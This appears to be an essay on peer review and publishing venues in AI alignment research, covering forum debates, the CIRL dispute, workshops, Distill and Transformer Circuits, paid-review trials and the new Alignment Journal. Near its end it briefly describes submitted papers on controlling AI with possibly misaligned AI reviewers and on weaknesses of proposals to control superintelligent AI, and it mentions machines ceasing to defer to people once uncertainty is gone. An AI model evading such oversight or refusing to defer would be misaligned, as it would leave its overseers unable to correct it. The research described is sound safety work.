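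Habryka wrote that many people he had talked to, including Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wanted more review in the field. Shah replied that his opinion was more mixed. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviewers would do any better. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing and to ignore the details, which he wanted to read about. He said that forum commenters rarely engaged with details and typically didn't know enough machine learning to judge those in a technical paper. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, felt the same way about a review on the Alignment Forum.

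One commenter objected that reviewers need not be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Detailed reviews still helped him decide how far to trust a result, because somebody else had already looked for the weak points. He wrote some himself, but usually sent them to the authors privately. Making them public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds.

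This weakens the hope that a forum could review research more comprehensively than a journal. Specialists criticise each other's work, but much of the criticism stays in private documents, where newcomers can't learn from it. Another commenter thought authors were also likely to seek feedback from people who already shared their views, since criticism from anyone else is uncomfortable to get and takes effort to use. That commenter was considering a journal that would pay for careful reviews.

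Cohen argued on the EA Forum that comments and votes are no substitute for expert review. Commenters are often not experts, and they can't stop a post from appearing, so authors take their objections less seriously. If an author and a critic are still arguing six replies down, the post stands and nobody reads the argument. Cohen admitted he didn't know which differences from academic review mattered most. His main argument was that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review, so a small community should not expect to invent something better from first principles.

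That argument proves less than he wanted. Disciplines may keep peer review because careers depend on it, which is the kind of trap Yudkowsky described. Cohen is more convincing about the comments themselves. A conference author who ignores a serious objection risks rejection, but a forum author can stop replying.

Cohen's own experience is harder to interpret. He had proved that a certain kind of very cautious AI agent would reach at least human-level intelligence without trying to kill everyone. The proof appeared at a leading conference on the theory of machine learning, but his Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. Cohen suspected that readers resisted the result because it would make them less pessimistic. Habryka thought the paper was just very dense, said that equally dense papers with gloomy conclusions also got little attention, and offered to look for a more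 approachable way to present it. Cohen also said that the agent would be impractical to run, which gave readers an ordinary reason to lose interest, though they could have asked whether anyone could fix that.

Conferences have a rough estimate of how unreliable their reviewing is, but nobody seems to have run a NeurIPS-style experiment on forum votes, for example by showing the same posts to two separate groups of users.

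### The argument over CIRL

The 2025 argument began when Hadfield-Menell wrote on Twitter that LessWrong's alignment community seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. It lasted five days, and Habryka was his main opponent. Hadfield-Menell's first example was an economist who had posted a theoretical paper on LessWrong. He said that readers attacked the paper's assumptions and ignored what followed from them, and that the economist never worked on alignment again. Habryka asked for a link, but Hadfield-Menell would not name the economist, so nobody could check the story.

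He turned to his own work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he published with Stuart Russell and two other colleagues in 2016. CIRL describes a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both want the game to go well by the person's standards, but only the person knows them. The robot does best by learning those standards from what the person does, and the person has a reason to teach it.

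Hadfield-Menell meant CIRL as a language for stating alignment problems precisely. For about ten years, he said, people from the LessWrong community came to his lab or found him at conferences to tell him that it did not solve alignment, which he had never claimed. They often raised "fully updated deference", the problem that once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to obey them. He already knew about this, and a follow-up paper of his had only set out conditions under which a machine that is unsure of its goal will let a person switch it off.

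He also had an example that others could check. A 2018 workshop paper from the safety community proposed dropping an assumption from one of his 2017 papers to allow for errors in the robot's model of the person. The 2017 paper had already analysed such errors.

Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on CIRL, and that at least five people had worked on the idea full time. He said he had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the topic. He thought the critics were answering Russell, who was far better known and had promoted CIRL in talks and a popular book as the way to build safe AI. Hadfield-Menell had never commented about it on LessWrong, and Habryka thought readers would have listened if he had.

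Hadfield-Menell said he had stayed away because he could see how the community treated academics. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, gave the example of a comment on one of his own posts, which Yudkowsky had begun by announcing "the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Habryka agreed that the tone was bad but did not think Yudkowsky had misread the post.

They also disagreed about how to read a paper. Hadfield-Menell wanted people to judge it by its claims, as reviewers do when they don't know who wrote it. Habryka said he would use everything available, including what a co-author says elsewhere. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to build AI the way Russell proposed, but it doesn't excuse confronting Hadfield-Menell with a claim his paper never made.

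Habryka eventually came to agree with Hadfield-Menell in part. After talking to another researcher who knew the work, he wrote a long summary accepting that Hadfield-Menell's interpretation had received little attention and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. But he opened the summary by disputing how closely academics follow their own norms, and Hadfield-Menell refused to read the rest.

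Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at Russell's centre in Berkeley who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, gave the most useful account. He agreed with Habryka that Russell had described CIRL differently and much more often, and that Hadfield-Menell had not made his case on LessWrong. On the quality of the discussion, he sided more with Hadfield-Menell. He guessed that the median commenter had not read the paper, or had read it only after hearing a lot of criticism, and noted that such commenters largely determine which posts and comments do well. He also thought that MIRI had been uncharitable.

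Chan did not think academics had done much better, though. Hadfield-Menell had said that academics could understand CIRL from the paper alone. But Chan remembered peer reviewers who mistook later work in the same line for a new algorithm and marked it down as a poor one, even when the authors had explained that it was a framework.

Chan thought that about 25 hours of work might have substantially improved the discussion on LessWrong. Someone like him could have used CIRL to analyse one of the alignment proposals that forum readers already cared about. He regretted never doing this.

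## Can workshops, web journals or a new journal combine speed with review?

Careful criticism of the kind Chan regretted not writing takes days to produce, and critics get little credit for it at a conference or on a forum. Several venues have tried to get more of it without making authors wait most of a year.

### Workshops and conference tracks

Workshops are the easiest of these venues to start, because a conference already provides the space and the audience. Hendrycks and four colleagues organised one on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS in 2022 and offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who explained well how their research related to extreme risks from AI. The prizes were large for a workshop and fitted Hendrycks's plan to make safety work prestigious.

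Mechanistic interpretability had workshops at ICML in July 2024 and NeurIPS in December 2025. The 2024 workshop gave its best paper prize to Kiho Park and three colleagues for a study of how language models represent categories, such as dogs being a kind of mammal. They then submitted the paper to ICLR, which accepted it for a talk in spring 2025. Specialists had reviewed and discussed the paper about nine months before ICLR took place.

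Park and his colleagues had good reason to submit their paper twice. Workshops accept a large share of submissions, so hiring committees learn little from a workshop paper, and a student who needs publications still has to go through the slow review process afterwards.

A track at a main conference solves the career problem. AAAI added a special track on AI alignment to its 2025 conference and kept it for 2026. Papers in the track appear in the conference's proceedings, and authors don't have to disguise alignment work as something else. But the track follows the conference's calendar, so authors submitted papers for the 2026 meeting at the start of August 2025 and got decisions in November.

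### Distill and Transformer Circuits

Olah helped found Distill in 2017 to publish machine-learning articles that would not work as PDFs. In one early article, readers could drag a slider to see how a setting called momentum changes the path a training algorithm takes. Distill also had editors, outside reviewers and permanent identifiers, so authors could cite its articles as journal papers.

Distill's volunteer editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021 and wrote that running the journal had burned them out. They had started it partly because they thought unusual formats needed a journal's approval to be respectable. By 2021 they thought the main obstacle was the effort each article took and the rare mix of scientific and design skills it required. They had also spent many hours helping authors improve drafts, which made it awkward to judge the same articles afterwards. Slow reviews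 were unfair to authors, and the editors increasingly thought that people who wanted to write in this style could self-publish.

Olah did so at Anthropic, an AI company he co-founded. In December 2021 his team launched Transformer Circuits, a website for its interpretability research that looks much like Distill. The team publishes when it is ready, with no outside editor or formal review. It sends drafts of some articles to researchers elsewhere and publishes their comments underneath. Several outside researchers, including one at Redwood Research, commented on a 2022 article about superposition that they had reproduced some of the results.

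Other researchers have cited several of these articles hundreds of times each, which weakens the argument that outsiders only take reviewed papers seriously. But others may not be able to repeat this success. Anthropic is famous and Olah already had a following, while an independent researcher with an equally well-designed website would probably get far fewer readers.

Anthropic also decides which results to publish and whom to ask for comments, and no commenter can stop an article from appearing. Some of the best-known studies examine its own Claude models. Outsiders can't inspect the internal workings of those models, so they can test the methods on open models but can't repeat the original experiments. The 2022 paper on competing neurons that Casper criticised came out on Transformer Circuits. A referee who knew the research on entanglement might well have asked for the paper to discuss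 that research.

### A trial with paid reviewers

ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, and its organisers wanted a publication that would connect the Alignment Forum and academia. The first issue of their conference journal had nine workshop papers from the 2024 meeting, according to *Proceedings of ILIAD*. The second issue accompanied ODYSSEY, a conference in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025, and submissions were due by 25 June.

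For ODYSSEY, the organisers tried offering reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also tried offering one reviewer of each accepted paper another $100 to write a public guide to it, which they called a "reviewer abstract" and now call a review summary. Papers averaged two and a half reviews at about $300 each, so the total for an accepted paper, including the guide, was about $850.

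Reviewers delivered their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers couldn't tell whether the money or the conference deadline had sped up the first reports. They had feared that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording of the summaries, but there was very little conflict.

The summaries are the best result of the trial. Reviewers were asked to write 150 to 500 words and to describe a paper's faults, not just call it weak. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on when an agent that follows a particular theory of decision-making would not want to rewrite itself. Herrmann explained the two main theorems, then warned that the formalism was dense, the theorems rested on strong assumptions, and readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. He wrote that the paper's contribution, and the reason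 to read it, was that it clarified concepts by making them formal. Soares had complained in 2018 that no AI venue would take a paper for this kind of progress, where the authors had merely become a little less confused.

Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, summarised a paper that gives a mathematical model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow. He pointed out that it did not explain why these abilities should appear so suddenly above a certain size. A reader learns more from such a review than from knowing that the paper was accepted, and can read it in a few minutes.

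### The Alignment Journal's plan

Jess Riedel, a physicist, and Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, drew on this trial when they announced a permanent journal in early 2026. They thought each existing type of venue had its own faults. Traditional journals are slow and often lack knowledge of the alignment literature. ML conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in capability, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops filter papers badly and cost a lot to attend. Forums are very fast, but only the most popular posts reliably get deep expert review.

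Riedel and MacKinlay chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to take papers all year and recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, which is hard at a conference where most reviewers are people who submitted papers that year. They thought conference deadlines made authors work faster but also made reviewers careless. They aimed to publish papers about a month after submission, though they did not expect to manage that at first.

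TMLR has taken papers all year since 2022. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) used to review all its papers at once for a yearly conference, but switched to rolling submissions on 29 October 2026. Its editors said the old system had assigned reviewers by availability and not necessarily by expertise. They now aim to decide within eight weeks, allowing three for the reviews and most of the rest for finding editors and reviewers. Authors whose papers are accepted in time still present them at the next conference.

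What sets the Alignment Journal apart is mainly the money. In *An Alignment Journal*, its founders proposed a starting schedule:

| Part of the payment | Proposed rate | Excellent 20-page review, two weeks early, with summary |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $100 plus $20 a page | $500 |
| Excellent quality | Doubles the base | $500 |
| Speed | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline | $200 |
| Review summary | $300 | $300 |
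| Total | | $1,500 |

An ordinary review of the same paper, delivered one week early, would earn $600. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. This can work for a small journal with donors, but at the same rate, reviewing every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $65 million.

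The schedule's speed bonus applies to the first report, but the delays at ODYSSEY came later, when reviewers had to reply to authors. In the example, $500 also depends on someone judging the review excellent. The founders expected arguments about such judgements and worried that editors might favour their friends. They also thought other academics might see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some reviewers can't accept payment, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas. The founders planned to let them direct the money to a charity, but admitted this was a much weaker incentive. They said they would change or drop the payments if the effects were bad.

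The summaries may take less work to write than Shah estimated for public reviews. The founders pointed out that most referees already begin a report by describing the paper and can reuse that text. Authors don't have to agree with a summary. If they can't accept it and the editor can't find a compromise, they can withdraw the paper.

Under the founders' plan, reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper privately with its authors. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. This gives reviewers some credit for good work, but a reviewer who gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous, as at a conference.

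Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they submit, and reviewers must disclose their use. The journal's own development work is mostly on using language models to suggest reviewers to the editors, who lose only a few seconds to a bad suggestion. The founders cited a survey in which 75 per cent of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept.

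### Who runs it and what it will publish

Eight senior editors control the journal's scholarly decisions. They include Hadfield-Menell, who had accused LessWrong's alignment community of keeping outsiders away; Vanessa Kosoy, who published infra-Bayesianism as a series of forum posts; and Jan Kulveit, who took part in the 2025 argument. The others include the philosopher Seth Lazar and professors of engineering and neuroscience. Until the board adopts formal rules, it has to settle editorial policy by consensus, including which papers to accept, even though some members have disagreed in public about how to read a paper. A separate advisory board includes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026.

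The journal's editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments whose value doesn't depend on any particular model or dataset. They also accept experiments that test such claims, and would like more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea where the author can explain the failure. A paper must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time.

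Editors will normally reject the following without sending them to reviewers:

- Interpretability papers that report what the authors found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.
- Tests of what models can do or tend to do, if they bring no theoretical or conceptual advance.
- Benchmarks and datasets.
- Training techniques whose main support is better performance.
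- Attacks and defences that ignore theory.
- Research agendas, position essays and surveys without a strong contribution of their own.

This leaves out much alignment research. Many papers at the interpretability workshops would fail the first test, and Hendrycks's programme of measurable progress depends on benchmarks. The journal is also unlikely to review governance work for now, so MIRI's recent workshop papers would have to be published elsewhere. A theoretical paper such as "Logical Induction" would fit very well.

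The scope disappointed some forum readers too. One thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy unclear even to its author. The reply was that the journal can't review a field until it has an editor who knows it, and that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. That is sensible for a journal that needs academics' respect, but the most exploratory forum work still has no reviewed venue. Another reader said that much of the intended work was theoretical AI safety and not strictly alignment. A third thought the announcement was full of phrases that would make ordinary academics feel it wasn't addressed to them, and MacKinlay and Riedel's team promised to write more conventionally.

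Doubts about peer review predate the new journal. A commenter on the 2021 proposal *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, who had several physics publications, said that the only useful thing a referee had ever told them was that an equation had a typo. The new journal tries to address this problem by choosing reviewers more carefully and paying them. This may produce better reports than the commenter received, but it can't increase the number of specialists in areas that have few.

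The journal normally requires papers to be on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers before submission, so readers don't have to wait for the review. It makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow, such as the review articles and position papers that arXiv now restricts. Acceptance by the journal might then help get these papers onto arXiv.

### The first submissions

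The founders first said that submissions might open in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit from 22 October. By then, the journal promised on its home page to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, and to publish a review summary with every paper. It listed no rates, so the $1,500 example is what the founders proposed and may not be what reviewers now earn.

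The journal had four papers under review that day and had not yet published any. One is about a person who relies on a panel of AI reviewers to approve another AI's actions, when any of the reviewers may have the wrong goals. Each reviewer says whether an action would be better for its own goals than a safe default. The paper proves that even if the panel may approve an action despite one objection, the person can be protected without any single reviewer having to be trustworthy. This holds if, whichever reviewer is removed, the person's interests can still be built by adding up the remaining reviewers' interests with no negative weights, apart from a term that never counts against the person.

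Another paper gives conditions under which optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to disaster. A third extends a proof that a sufficiently general agent must contain a model of its surroundings, so that the proof also covers agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. The fourth reviews the weaknesses of more than 20 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

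Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper, much as forum readers choose which posts to criticise, but an editor decides whether they are qualified. The four papers needed nine reviewers between them; the journal had found three, and two of the papers had none yet.

When a paper disappears from the public list without being published, readers can tell that it was rejected or withdrawn. The founders said most feedback on this was positive, but academics from fields where rejections stay private may be more reluctant to submit.

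Opening submissions to everyone will also bring in weaker papers. When a reader asked for a filter against low-quality AI writing, Riedel said the editors expected to reject bad submissions by hand at first, whether or not AI had written them. He did not know how soon they would need automated help.

The founders have said that the journal could fail by becoming another bottleneck where people chase status, or by wasting researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on how long reviews take, how much work reviewers do and how satisfied authors are, and to continue only if the community responds well. Accepted papers will stay online even if the journal closes.
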